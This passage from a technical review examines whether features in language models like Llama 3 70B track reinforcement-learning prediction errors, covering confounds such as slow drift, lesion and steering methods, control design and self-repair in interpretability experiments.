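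A signal can also meet only some of the criteria for a prediction error. In *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning*, Liu, Linnell and Bach (2026) measured sweating, pupil size, heart rhythm and breathing in 293 people who learned which cues predicted an electric shock. All four measures differed between shock and no shock, and in the larger of the two datasets they also differed between unexpected and expected omissions of the shock. Either result could be mistaken for evidence of prediction errors. But the responses did not rise or fall steadily with the chance of a shock (20%, 50% or 80%), which rules out both a signed error and plain surprise.

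*An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* (Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues, 2012) describes a test that would carry over to a transformer. Seventeen people chose gambles with stated odds of winning or losing a pound while the researchers recorded magnetic fields from their brains. The researchers looked for activity that changed with the odds in opposite directions for wins and losses, changed within wins and within losses separately, and was equal for wins and losses that were certain in advance. They found it about 320 milliseconds after the outcome. Separate signals for the outcome and its probability had appeared at about 200 milliseconds.

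They also checked a well-known electrical response to feedback, defined as the difference between the responses to wins and to losses. The difference was robust, but the separate responses to wins and losses did not meet the conditions. Such a difference can change with the odds even if only the response to wins changes.

For a language model, the prompt could read: "Machine B pays 9 points with probability 0.25 and 1 point otherwise. You play B. You win 9 points." By varying the odds and the payout, the researcher can make every comparison the conditions require without having to estimate a learning rate. The researcher should record activations at a word after the number, such as "points", because "9" and "1" are different tokens and would produce different activations even without a prediction error.

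The important comparison is between a rare 9 and a rare 1. Language models learn by predicting the next token, so any of them could be expected to have a signal for unlikely tokens, and that signal would respond to both numbers. But passing this test would show only that the network registers errors against stated odds. It could still learn from the outcomes of earlier rounds without using a prediction error.

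### False matches from slow drift

Values change slowly over a session, and so does much brain activity, so the two can correlate even when they are unrelated. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random, independently of any task, and used the standard method to regress their activity on action values from a separate simulated learning experiment. The method classified 42% of these neurons as "action-value neurons", the same share as among simulated neurons whose firing did follow an action value.

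Real neurons gave similar results. The researchers paired recordings from a monkey's motor cortex and from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats with values from the simulated game, which none of the animals had played. The method still found action values in 36% of the monkey's neurons and 23% of the rats' neurons.

The standard significance test goes wrong because it treats trials as independent. If two unrelated series each correlate with their own previous step at $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, and this memory fades geometrically, then $n$ trials count as only about

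$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1 - \rho_1\rho_2}{1 + \rho_1\rho_2}$$

If a feature and the signal it is compared with each have a correlation of 0.95 between successive moves, the 320 moves of one grid-world transcript carry about as much information as 16 independent moves. Chance correlations between the two then have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so roughly two thirds of unrelated features would pass the usual 5% threshold for 320 observations, which is a correlation of 0.11.

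Collecting more trials does not solve this problem. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the session length, the share of false matches did not fall. For a pure random walk, that share grows with the number of trials because the threshold for a significant correlation drops while chance correlations stay large.

Their remedy is the same swap used as a control for probes. A neuron's activity has to match the values from its own session better than it matches the values from other sessions. In recordings from the basal ganglia of rats, the standard method classified 32% of neurons as representing action values, compared with 3.6% under the new threshold. The stricter test also missed more true value neurons in simulations, finding 29% of them instead of 42%. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, a later paper on the same dispute, accepts that slow fluctuations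 in both activity and value make a genuine correlation hard to prove.

A feature's activity in a transformer can trend over time because the prompt grows and the episodes in it become more alike. Random drift is a minor worry when a researcher tests one fixed feature across 100 runs, because it would raise the correlation in some runs and lower it in others, but a trend that all runs share would not average out. To check for a shared trend in the two-step task, the researcher could correlate the feature's activity in each run with the prediction errors from the other 99. If these mismatched correlations averaged 0.5, the feature's correlation of 0.58 with errors from the same run would be weak evidence that it tracks prediction errors. If they were near zero, time in the task could not explain the 0.58.

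Demircan and colleagues report no such test. Their two variants with mid-run changes help rule out a signal that only tracks elapsed time, because the plotted feature jumps again when the rules change. Cross-run pairing would be a harsh test on their standard task. Rewards in that task never vary, so different runs produce similar errors, and even a perfect error feature would match the wrong run fairly well. Giving each run its own payoffs and its own moment of change would make the test fairer.

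### Value or preference

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found a separate problem that noise-free recordings would not remove. They simulated a learner that adjusts its probability of choosing an action directly from rewards, without computing values. Neurons that represented this probability still passed as action-value neurons in 38% of cases.

The probability of choosing action 1 tends to rise with the fitted value of action 1 and fall with that of action 2, so a neuron that represents this probability tends to correlate with both values. Often only one of the two correlations reaches significance. Researchers using the standard method then conclude that the neuron represents that value alone, as if the other correlation were zero.

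A better test uses the sum and the difference of the two values, because

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Q_1 + Q_2,\; Q_1 - Q_2) = \mathrm{Var}(Q_1) - \mathrm{Var}(Q_2)$$

If the values of two actions have equal variance, their sum and difference are uncorrelated. A neuron that encodes the value of one action should then correlate with both the sum and the difference, while a neuron that encodes a preference should correlate only with the difference. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein tested for both correlations in simulated sessions that randomly mixed four marked contexts, each with its own payoff rates. To keep the regressors from drifting, they used the true payoff rates late in the session. The test classified 32% of the value neurons and only 5% of the preference neurons as encoding value.

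The same design would work in a prompt with four coloured pairs of slot machines. It would help interpret the Llama feature that seemed to follow the value of going left but could equally follow the probability of going left. A game in which left and right both became more valuable would distinguish the two.

### Changing the rewards in Llama's transcripts

In the grid world, Llama might have predicted the agents' next moves from their earlier moves alone. To check this, Demircan and colleagues gave it the same moves with the rewards altered in three ways.

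One set of prompts replaced each reward with +1 or −1 at random, whether or not the agent had reached the goal. Llama predicted the moves better with the true rewards. Another set left the rewards out. This made no difference while the agents were still exploring, but later it made Llama's predictions slightly worse. The plotted difference in the probability Llama assigned to the agent's actual move stays below about 0.07. The final set swapped the signs, so that ordinary steps earned +1 and the goal earned −1. This also hurt the predictions, but less than leaving the rewards out.

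So Llama does use the rewards, but the sign-swapped result is hard to reconcile with the idea that it uses them as Q-learning does. A Q-learner given the swapped rewards would learn to wander and avoid the goal, so it should predict agents heading for the goal less well than an observer with no rewards would. Llama's predictions were better with the swapped rewards than with none. Swapped rewards still mark which move ended the episode, so Llama may have used them partly as labels. Or it may have inferred from the moves that these agents were seeking the −1. In either case, it did more than add up the rewards as given.

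The researchers also trained a Q-learning agent on the random rewards and correlated Llama's features with that agent's values and errors. These correlations were generally lower than those with the true agent's values and errors. This is evidence against the features following only the moves, because the moves are the same in both cases. It is weak evidence against the features tracking time in the task, because a feature that merely changed with the length of the transcript would also match the true agent's errors but not the random-reward agent's. The true agent's errors begin at −1 and move towards zero, while the random-reward agent's begin at +1 or −1 and average about zero.

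These prompts could be used more directly by recording the candidate feature itself while Llama reads the sign-swapped version. The first error in a transcript is −1 in the original and +1 after the swap, although the moves are identical. A real error feature should therefore respond in opposite directions to the two versions, while features for novelty, position or time should not change.

### Remembering the best episode

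A reviewer suggested the Look-up model, which copies the episode with the highest total reward so far. If that episode passed through the current square, the model favours the move made there, and a fitted temperature sets how strongly. Otherwise it chooses a move at random.

The Look-up model did about as well as Llama in the original grid because every episode began at the same square and the agents settled on one route, but it fell to about chance in the 7 by 7 grid with random starts. On squares that the agent had passed through in earlier episodes but never started from, the Look-up model did no better than guessing, while Llama gave the agent's moves much higher probabilities, close to the Q-learning agent's own.

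This rules out the Look-up model, but the model was bound to fail in the larger grid. An episode of $n$ moves earns $-1$ for each move but the last and $+1$ for reaching the goal, a total of $2 - n$. The best episode is therefore the shortest, which with random starts is one that happened to begin near the goal. If an agent starts next to the goal and steps straight in, the Look-up model specifies a move for only one of the 48 squares and never replaces it with anything more useful.

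A slightly better memory would avoid this by storing, for each square, the move that led to the goal in the fewest remaining steps in any episode. It would cover most of the grid after a few dozen episodes and still compute no prediction errors.

An even simpler explanation is that the model tracks distance to the goal. The prompt gives each position as a pair of coordinates, so the model could locate the goal after one completed episode and then predict moves that bring the agent closer. Distance could also account for the value features. With a discount of 0.99, the value of a square $d$ moves from the goal is close to $2 - d$, so a feature for distance would match the learned values almost perfectly. Adding walls or squares with extra penalties would help distinguish distance from value, because the squares nearest the goal would no longer necessarily be the most valuable.

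No one has tested either of these alternatives on Llama. No one has tested novelty and surprise in the two tasks with rewards either, or preference as an explanation of the value features. The repetition model was tested only as an explanation of Llama's choices in the two-step task, and only in a rigid form.

### A task without rewards

The last task in the study has no reward, so reward cannot be confused with prediction error. Llama read a list of words that followed a random walk on a hidden graph. The graph had 15 nodes in three communities of five. Each node had four neighbours, and two bottleneck nodes in each community connected it to the other communities. Each of the 20 runs had 401 words and assigned different words to the nodes.

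Llama had to predict the next word. Each step of the walk went to one of four neighbours at random, so no predictor could be right more than 25% of the time in the long run. Llama reached 25% accuracy after about 100 steps. From about block 20 onward, a linear classifier trained on the other runs could detect whether the current word was a bottleneck, although predicting the next word does not require this information.

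Temporal-difference learning can operate here too, by predicting future states instead of future rewards. The *successor representation* is a table with an entry for every pair of states:

$$M(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}(s_t = s') \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

The entry is the number of visits to $s'$ that a walk starting from $s$ will make, with later visits counting for less. A learner can build the table from errors, one row at a time:

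$$\delta_t = \mathbf{1}_{s_t} + \gamma M(s_{t+1}, :) - M(s_t, :)$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the current state and 0 elsewhere. The error is now a list as well, with one number for each state.

Demircan and colleagues compared the successor representation with a learner that only counts how often each word follows each other word, which gives a transition matrix $T$. The best features matched the successor representation at 0.62 and the transition matrix at 0.49. The gap was much larger for the learning signals. Features matched the successor error at 0.60, but matched the counting learner's surprise, which is based on the logarithm of each transition's probability, at only 0.18. These figures average the best match for each state in each run, so selection raises all of them. The ordering was the same with a method that compares whole sets of activity without picking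 features, and it was also the same in Gemma and Qwen.

The researchers conclude that Llama acquires its knowledge of the graph through temporal-difference learning. But the successor representation does not have to come from errors. After $t$ steps, the chance of moving from one state to another is an entry of $T^t$, so

$$M = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \cdots = (I - \gamma T)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose there are two states, every transition has a probability of 0.5, and $\gamma = 0.5$. Then

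$$I - \gamma T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

A learner that counted transitions and then did this calculation would have exactly the table that temporal-difference learning approaches. So the match with $M$ shows at most what Llama's activity represents, not how Llama learned it.

A network could obtain $M$ without counting if it kept a fading record of recent words, in which a word from $k$ steps ago has weight $\gamma^k$. On this graph every link works in both directions and every node has four neighbours, so the walk's past looks statistically like its future. The record, averaged over all visits to a state, therefore equals that state's row of $M$. Attention can produce a similar record by giving more weight to recent words.

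The successor representation's advantage over the transition matrix, 0.62 against 0.49, may also come from features that only mark which community the current word belongs to. On the usual version of this graph, where the two bottlenecks of a community are not neighbours, such a feature would correlate on average at 0.94 with the columns of the successor representation and at 0.72 with those of the transition matrix. This is because the successor representation, with a discount of 0.99, covers many future steps and mostly reflects communities, while the transition matrix covers only one and mostly reflects neighbours. Removing community membership from both tables before the comparison would show whether any advantage remained.

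The gap between 0.60 and 0.18 is harder to explain this way, but the two series are not equally easy to match. The researchers averaged the successor error over the whole history of the walk, so it changes gradually and allows larger chance matches. Their formula for surprise covers a single transition, so surprise jumps from word to word. Averaging both over the same window would remove this difference.

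## Switching a candidate feature off

A researcher can test whether Llama's choices depend on the feature that resembles a prediction error by lesioning the feature, which means switching it off, and comparing the model's choices with and without it. The tests so far can't show this because they don't interfere with the network.

### Running a lesion

The researcher runs the model up to the end of one block, encodes the activity vector $x$ at the chosen token, sets the candidate's activation $z_j$ to zero and decodes the result. The decoded vector replaces $x$, and the remaining blocks run on it. If $d_j$ is the feature's direction and $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's ordinary reconstruction of $x$, the new vector is

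$$x' = \hat{x} - z_j d_j$$

The procedure therefore removes the feature and also replaces the real activity with a reconstruction, which is never exact. The replacement can be the bigger change. If the autoencoder explains 85% of the variance and 30 features share that equally, removing one of them takes out less than 3% of the variance, but the reconstruction has already lost 15%.

One remedy is an extra run in which the activity passes through the autoencoder with nothing zeroed. Another is to subtract only the feature's own contribution,

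$$x' = x - z_j d_j$$

which keeps everything that the autoencoder failed to capture. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses this subtraction on a network that processes images, and Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, use it on language models. Demircan and colleagues replaced the whole vector with the altered reconstruction.

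Researchers can also replace a feature's activation with a value other than zero. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that zero has no special meaning for most activations. They consider the average activation slightly better, and usually prefer a value recorded while the model reads a different prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that such choices can change the conclusions, and suggests that some methods may push the model outside its normal range.

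Setting a sparse autoencoder feature to zero turns it off, but zero may not represent "no prediction error". Suppose the feature's activation is 3 after an outcome that is better than expected and 1 after one that is worse. Setting it to 0 would make every outcome look more disappointing than any in the game, whereas setting it to 2 would remove the difference between good and bad outcomes.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They use pairs of prompts that differ only in the signal of interest. If the feature's activation is $a$ on the prompt under study and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, then replacing $a$ with $v$ gives a dose of

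$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes it, and −1 reverses it. In the example, zeroing the feature gives a dose of −2 after a good outcome and +2 after a bad one. This reverses and doubles the signal after a good outcome and doubles it after a bad one, although the researcher meant to remove both.

The researcher also has to decide how many tokens and blocks to edit. Editing one token in one block tests most precisely what matters there, but attention can bring the same information back from other tokens. Editing every token in several blocks prevents this but disrupts the model's other computations more. Guo and colleagues zero features at every token except the first, because a feature that is inactive at the last token can still affect the answer from an earlier one.

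Heimersheim and Nanda favour measuring the effect by the difference between the model's scores for two answers, such as "left" and "right". Probabilities can exaggerate or hide an effect, because adding 2 to a score can raise an answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Points earned are an even cruder measure. The weakness of the score difference is that almost any damage to the model will pull it towards zero.

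### The lesions in Llama 3 70B

Before each of Llama's choices in the two-step task, Demircan and colleagues zeroed the block-34 feature that best matched the prediction error. Llama then earned significantly fewer points, and the Q-learning model predicted its choices less well. When they instead zeroed the block-34 feature that correlated least with the error, the Q-learning fit did not get worse.

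Both lesions sent the activity through the same autoencoder, so reconstruction error alone is unlikely to explain the worse fit. There is no such control for the points, where the researchers compare only the lesioned model with the intact one.

They also scaled the feature by −10, and the best matches to both values and errors in later blocks became substantially weaker. An earlier preprint by Demircan and colleagues describes the feature as "clamped" instead of "scaled", which would be a different experiment. Scaling turns an activation of 0.5 into −5 and leaves 0 at 0, whereas clamping sets both to −10.

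If the feature was in fact multiplied by −10, it still carries the same information, so missing information does not explain the weaker matches. If later blocks use the feature as an error, they would receive one with the wrong sign and ten times the size, which could well distort the values.

But the size of the change alone could have the same effect. Suppose the feature normally supplies 3% of the vector's squared length and is at right angles to the rest. After scaling, its squared length is about three times that of everything else combined. Each later block rescales its input to a standard length before using it, which would reduce every other signal to about half its usual strength. Later matches could then weaken even if the feature had nothing to do with learning.

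In the grid world, where Llama predicted other agents' moves, Demircan and colleagues zeroed four of the features that closely matched the prediction error, each in a different block. Llama's predictions became significantly worse, while zeroing the least correlated features in the same blocks changed them very little. The researchers chose several features to get a stronger effect, so the result does not show how much any one of them matters. Zeroing or scaling the four features also weakened the matches to values and errors.

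This task gives better evidence than the two-step task. The transcripts came from the agents, so Llama read the same moves and rewards with and without the lesion. In the two-step task, a lesion changes Llama's own choices and therefore the rewards it sees, so the series of values and errors changes too.

In the graph task, the researchers zeroed the feature in block 64 that best matched the successor error. Llama's accuracy in predicting the next word fell from 24.3% to 18.9%. The highest expected accuracy is 25%, which Llama would get by always naming one of the current word's four neighbours. About 97% of its guesses therefore named a neighbour before this change, and about 76% did afterwards. Picking any of the 15 words at random would name a neighbour 27% of the time, so by this measure Llama lost about 30% of its advantage over random guessing.

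That loss is surprisingly large for one feature, since the successor error is a list of 15 numbers and a feature can carry only one number at each step. Demircan and colleagues report neither a control lesion nor a run with nothing zeroed for this task, so reconstruction error could account for some or all of the drop.

### Fairer controls

The feature least correlated with the prediction error is a weak control. The last reward, the values and the current state all tend to correlate with the error, so a feature unrelated to the error may be unrelated to them too. It may also be active on so few trials that zeroing it does almost nothing. A larger effect from zeroing the candidate than from zeroing this control shows only that a feature involved in the game matters more than one that isn't.

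Correlation is a poor guide to what switching a feature off will do. Guo and colleagues give the example of Gemma-2-9B completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature that a statistical importance test ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd changed the activity only a quarter as much, but raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

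A better prediction comes from the gradient $g$, which gives the change in the output for a small change in each entry of the activity vector. For a lesion at one token,

$$\text{effect on the output} \approx -z_j\, d_j^\top g$$

Across four combinations of model and autoencoder, this formula correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of the single-feature lesions that had any effect. Linear probes did so in 17% to 35%. One backward pass per prompt gives the estimate for every feature, so a researcher needs little compute to find controls whose expected effect is as large as the candidate's.

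Other studies match controls on activity. *PhysSAE* (2026), which examines networks that solve physics equations, uses the ten features closest to the target in mean activation and in the length of their direction vectors. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds other features in random order until the control lesion removes a vector about as long as the one the target lesion removes. A control for a prediction error should also match the target feature's variance, since a feature that hardly changes carries little information about individual trials.

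| Comparison | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The autoencoder with nothing zeroed | Reconstruction error did the damage |
| Features with a similar mean, variance and direction length | Losing any equally active feature would do the same |
| Features with a similar predicted effect on the output | Any equally strong push on the output would do the same |
| A feature for the latest reward | Llama needs the reward, not the error |
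| The same lesion during an unrelated task | The lesion makes Llama worse at everything |

Zeroing the reward feature is the most demanding of these controls. A prediction error is calculated partly from the reward, so zeroing either feature could make Llama learn less from the points. If zeroing either one did equal harm, there would be no reason to prefer the prediction error as the explanation.

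A general loss of skill would reproduce both main results of the two-step lesion. Suppose Q-learning gives the better option a probability of 0.9, and Llama chooses it 90% of the time. The average negative log-likelihood is then 0.33 per choice. If a lesion makes a fifth of Llama's choices random, Llama picks the better option 82% of the time and the average rises to 0.50. Llama also earns fewer points, even though its learning is unchanged.

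*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures how specific the damage is by dividing the damage to the target by the damage to everything else. A ratio near 1 means general damage. For Llama, "everything else" could include questions about the transcript, such as where going left led in the last episode. Refitting the Q-learning model to Llama's choices after the lesion would also help show whether the damage is specific. More random choices should mainly lower the fitted inverse temperature, whereas a weaker learning signal should lower the fitted learning rate. Demircan and colleagues used a preset learning rate, so their comparison can't separate these two effects.

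The result may also depend on the autoencoder. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, zeroed features that respond to a single word, using autoencoders from three families. This significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and autoencoder. But with one family, the word returned to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. The autoencoder family mattered more than the model's size.

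Demircan and colleagues could check this by training a second autoencoder from a different random seed and zeroing the feature that best matches the original one. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* offers a criterion under which a lesion carries over if the second effect differs from the original by at most half the original's size.

### Recovery in later blocks

After the lesion in block 64, the match to the successor error soon recovered in later blocks, but the match to the successor representation stayed lower. In block 65, the graph's three communities were no longer clearly separated.

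The error match could recover because attention in later blocks fetches information from other tokens, or because other features in block 64 carried part of the signal all along. The recovery makes it harder to blame the drop in accuracy on a missing error, since later blocks had a signal that matched the error about as well as before. Llama may have needed the error in the few blocks just after the lesion, before it returned. A simpler explanation is that the lesion damaged Llama's map of the graph directly, either because the feature was part of that map or because the reconstruction was poor.

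Later parts of a network often compensate for a lesion. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer was disabled, another compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that work at about 70% of the lost effect, so the lesion shows only the remaining 30%. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation in several model families. It was usually incomplete, varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the lost effect.

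Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this is not repair. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, and varied the strength of their intervention on the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably and nearly linearly. Most of these already worked against the verdict in the intact model.

Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the score for the right answer, and a later component subtracts 70% of whatever the neuron adds. Removing the neuron lowers the score by only 0.3, because the subtraction stops too. This looks as if a backup had made up 70% of the loss, though none has switched on. The evidence comes from one task with the answer read at one token, so it may not apply to learning from rewards.

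On either account, a lesion can make a feature look less important than it is. If two features carry the same signal and either is enough, zeroing one may change nothing because the other compensates. A lesion with no effect is therefore weak evidence that Llama does not use prediction errors. Compensation affects how much the output changes, but it does not explain why a signal that matches the error reappears in later blocks.

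### Removing an error at the moment of choice

In Q-learning, the prediction error updates the values at feedback, when the reward or the next state arrives. The choice depends only on the values. Yet Demircan and colleagues zeroed the feature at "pick", before Llama made the choice whose outcome would produce the next error.

The error from the previous transition could still be present at "pick", but it doesn't help with the current choice. For example, after Llama goes left into the apple state, that error changes the value of going left from the start, but Llama now has to choose between two actions in the apple state. Removing only the newest error from a textbook Q-learner would not change how it chooses between those two actions.

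A learner that goes over its last four transitions before each choice, as the averaging window suggests, could use some of the errors immediately. But with the learning rate of 0.1, an error of 4 points would change a value by only 0.4.

One explanation is that Llama stores no running values and instead recomputes them from the whole record at every choice. Block 34 might then compute an error that later blocks use to correct a value at the same token. Demircan and colleagues cite work in which simplified transformers learned temporal-difference methods, though those networks, unlike Llama, were trained on reinforcement-learning problems. This explanation would fit the weaker value matches after scaling.

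Another possibility is that the lesion affects later choices. Attention in the blocks after 34 can carry the altered activity at earlier "pick" tokens to later tokens, so a missing error could impair learning from then on. This requires the earlier edits to stay in place, either because the software keeps the altered activity in memory or because the researcher repeats the edits each time the prompt grows. If each run edits only the latest "pick", the activity at earlier ones is unaltered when the model makes its next choice. Demircan and colleagues say they replaced the activity "before each choice", which fits either procedure.

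The feature might also track something other than a prediction error, such as how much reward recent choices have brought or how strongly Llama prefers one option. Removing such a signal at "pick" would change the choice directly, so the timing of the effect would not be odd.

To find out why the feature matters, researchers could zero it only at the current "pick" token in one experiment and only at earlier "pick" tokens in another. If it matters because the model uses it at later tokens, only zeroing it at the earlier tokens should impair the model's performance.

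Researchers could also switch the feature off only from episode 20, after Llama has learned the game, and leave all earlier tokens intact. A Q-learner that stopped computing prediction errors at that point would keep choosing well until the rewards changed. If Llama's choices got worse immediately, the feature would have to affect the choice itself, either as a preference or as part of a calculation that Llama repeats for every choice.

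The most direct test would remove the prediction error at the tokens where Q-learning uses it, which give the number of points or the name of the new state. This would require training new autoencoders, because the existing ones for the two-step task were trained only on "pick" tokens.

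## Changing a candidate feature and predicting the choice

Switching a feature off can show that a language model plays worse without it, but many kinds of damage also make a model play worse. A stronger test is to change the feature by a chosen amount and compare the model's choices with a prediction made in advance. Damage tends to pull choices towards chance, which is 50% when there are two machines to choose from. Suppose a model picks the left machine 65% of the time, and one change to a feature raises that to 89% while the opposite change lowers it to 29%. Both results are further from 50% than the original rate, so general damage is a poor explanation for either. The learning equations also predict the size of each shift, so a feature can fail the test even if changing it moves the choice in the right direction.

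### Steering and patching

*Steering* adds a direction to the network's activity while it runs. If $h$ is the residual stream at the chosen block and token, and $\hat{v}$ is a direction of length 1, the steered activity is

$$h' = h + \varepsilon\,\hat{v}$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the strength. To raise a value by a known amount, the researcher first measures how the feature's activation changes with the fitted value in ordinary runs. If the activation rises by $k$ for each point of value, then $\varepsilon = k\Delta$ should act like raising the value by $\Delta$. This assumes that the feature carries the whole value signal. If it carries only half, the choice will shift by about half as much as predicted.

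*Patching* instead copies activity from one run into another. In a bandit, two prompts could differ only in machine B's past payouts, so that B has a value of 0.9 in one and 0.4 in the other. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions of copying can give different results. Suppose two features both carry B's high value, and either is enough for later blocks to use it. Copying one of them from the high-value run into the low-value run will then make the model favour B. Copying the same feature in the other direction may do nothing, because the other feature still carries the high value. If later blocks need both features, the pattern reverses. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss a feature that affects the choice.

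Activity in the last blocks is close to the output scores, so editing almost any direction that separates "left" from "right" in those layers will move the choice, whether or not the direction represents a value. If the researcher edits too early a layer, the model may not yet have gathered the payouts, or later blocks may overwrite the change. The researcher should edit a value at the token just before a choice, and an error at feedback. If the model writes several words before it answers, the edit may have to continue through those words, because the blocks before the edit still read the original prompt at each new token.

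The change also has to keep the activity within its normal range. Suppose every machine awards between 0 and 1 point. Raising a value from 0.4 to 0.9 gives a value that occurs in the game, but raising 0.7 by the same amount gives 1.2, which is impossible. The researcher can check that the new activation is within the range seen in unaltered runs, that the whole vector has a normal length, and that it is about as close to recorded vectors as they are to one another. The model should still assign nearly all its probability to valid answers. Adding random vectors of the same size shows how much an arbitrary change of that size affects the choice. A change can pass all these checks and still not fit the context, for example if it gives a high value to a machine that has lost every round in the prompt.

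### What a changed value should do

Suppose the fitted softmax sensitivity $\beta$ is 3 and the left machine's value is 0.2 higher than the right machine's. With two options, the softmax rule becomes

$$\log\frac{p(\text{left})}{p(\text{right})} = \beta\,(Q_{\text{left}} - Q_{\text{right}})$$

The left side, the log-odds of choosing left, equals $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$, which is a probability of 0.65. Raising the left machine's coded value by 0.5 widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.7 and raises the log-odds to 2.1, so the probability should rise to 0.89. Lowering it by 0.5 instead should give log-odds of −0.9 and a probability of 0.29.

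The edit should move the log-odds by 1.5 whatever the starting gap, so researchers should compare log-odds across prompts rather than probabilities. From an even choice, the same edit raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.82, which is 32 percentage points instead of 24.

A feature that favours the word "left" could produce the same shift. Researchers can rule this out by using a feature for the value of the first-listed machine and changing which machine comes first. The edit should then favour B in some prompts and K in others. Unlike an edit that only makes one answer more likely, an edit to a value should also change the payout the model predicts. If asked, the model should predict 0.5 more points from that machine, and the prediction error at the machine's next payout should be 0.5 lower.

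### What a changed error should do

Suppose machine B has just paid out and the researcher adds 0.5 to the coded error at that token. With a learning rate of 0.3, B's value rises by an extra $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$, and the log-odds of choosing B rise by $3 \times 0.15 = 0.45$. If the log-odds would have been 0.6 without the added error, the probability of choosing B goes from 0.65 to 0.74.

The shift should then fade. When B pays again, the learner expects 0.15 more than it otherwise would, so the new error is 0.15 lower and the update takes back 30% of the extra value. After $n$ more plays of B, the shift in log-odds is

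$$\beta\,\alpha\,\Delta\,(1-\alpha)^n$$

where $\Delta$ is the amount added to the error. This gives 0.45, then 0.315, then 0.22. To measure the fading, the researcher has to write the later rounds into the prompt, so that the steered and unsteered runs contain the same choices and payouts. If the player tries K in between, the basic rule leaves B's extra value untouched.

The edit should also not change the current choice. An edit made at feedback cannot change it, because the choice is already in the text. A more informative test adds the error just before a choice, where a textbook Q-learner would make the same choice with or without the edit.

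The same edit should make the model more likely to choose B when added after B's payout, and K when added after K's payout. A direction that pushes the model toward a particular answer would favour the same machine both times.

| Result | Reading it counts against | Likelier explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The edit favours one letter, whichever machine has that letter | Value | A bias towards a word |
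| Small edits do nothing and only extreme ones move the choice | Value | The activity has left its normal range |
| An edit after K's payout still favours B | Prediction error | A push on the answer |
| An edit just before a choice changes that choice | Prediction error, as Q-learning uses it | A value or preference, or values that the model recomputes at each choice |
| The shift disappears once the player tries another machine | Prediction error | A tendency to repeat the last choice |
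| The shift stays at 0.45 after more plays of the same machine | Prediction error, as Q-learning uses it | A running total that later expectations do not correct |

None of these results shows whether a feature represents the error or the reward, because adding 0.5 to either has exactly the same effect in the update rule, including how the effect fades. Patching can distinguish them. Suppose choosing B earns 0.5 points in two prompts, but earlier rounds have led the player to expect 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second, so the errors are 0.3 and −0.3. Copying the second error into the first prompt lowers the error there by 0.6, which should lower B's later log-odds by $3 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. A feature for the reward has the same activation in both prompts, so copying it should change nothing.

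No prediction of this kind was made for the lesions in Llama 3 70B. Other researchers have changed value-like signals and measured the effect on choices, but the signals in the studies below did not come from a cognitive model fitted to the language model's choices.

### Pain, pleasure and points

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, had the chat model Gemma-2-9B-it pick 1, 2 or 3 and earn that many points. Some prompts added that picking 3 would cause pain, and others that picking 2 would bring pleasure. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, the model picked 3 in all 50 trials. When picking 3 would cause pain, it almost always switched to 2. When picking 2 would bring pleasure, it did so in about 98% of trials if the prompt rated the pleasure on a numerical scale, but in only one of 400 if the prompt described it in words. This dependence on wording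 is evidence against a stable preference for pleasure.

The researchers studied the first 16 of the model's 42 blocks. They computed a steering direction by subtracting the average activity on pain prompts from the average on pleasure prompts. They added this direction at the last token with strengths from −200 to 200, and measured the score for "2" minus the score for "3". Without steering, this difference was 1.25, which gives "2" a probability of 0.78 when only those two digits are considered.

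In the residual stream at layer 15, the largest shifts in the margin were +0.94 and −1.56, which correspond to probabilities of 0.90 and 0.42. At the output of the attention operation in layer 14, they were +2.00 and −2.19, which correspond to 0.96 and 0.28. The negative shifts moved the margin past zero, reversing the model's preference, so general damage is not enough to explain them.

But small edits had almost no effect, and at layer 13 the effect reversed, with +200 lowering the margin by 0.69 and −200 raising it by 0.56. Bianco and Shiller warn that such large edits may push the activity outside its normal range, and recommend that later work scale edits to the activity's natural variation. Steering along a direction that acts directly on the scores for "2" and "3" moved the margin by about 50 to 60, which confirms that their edits reached the output. However, they report no results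 for random directions, so it is unclear how much an edit of size 200 in an arbitrary direction would move the margin.

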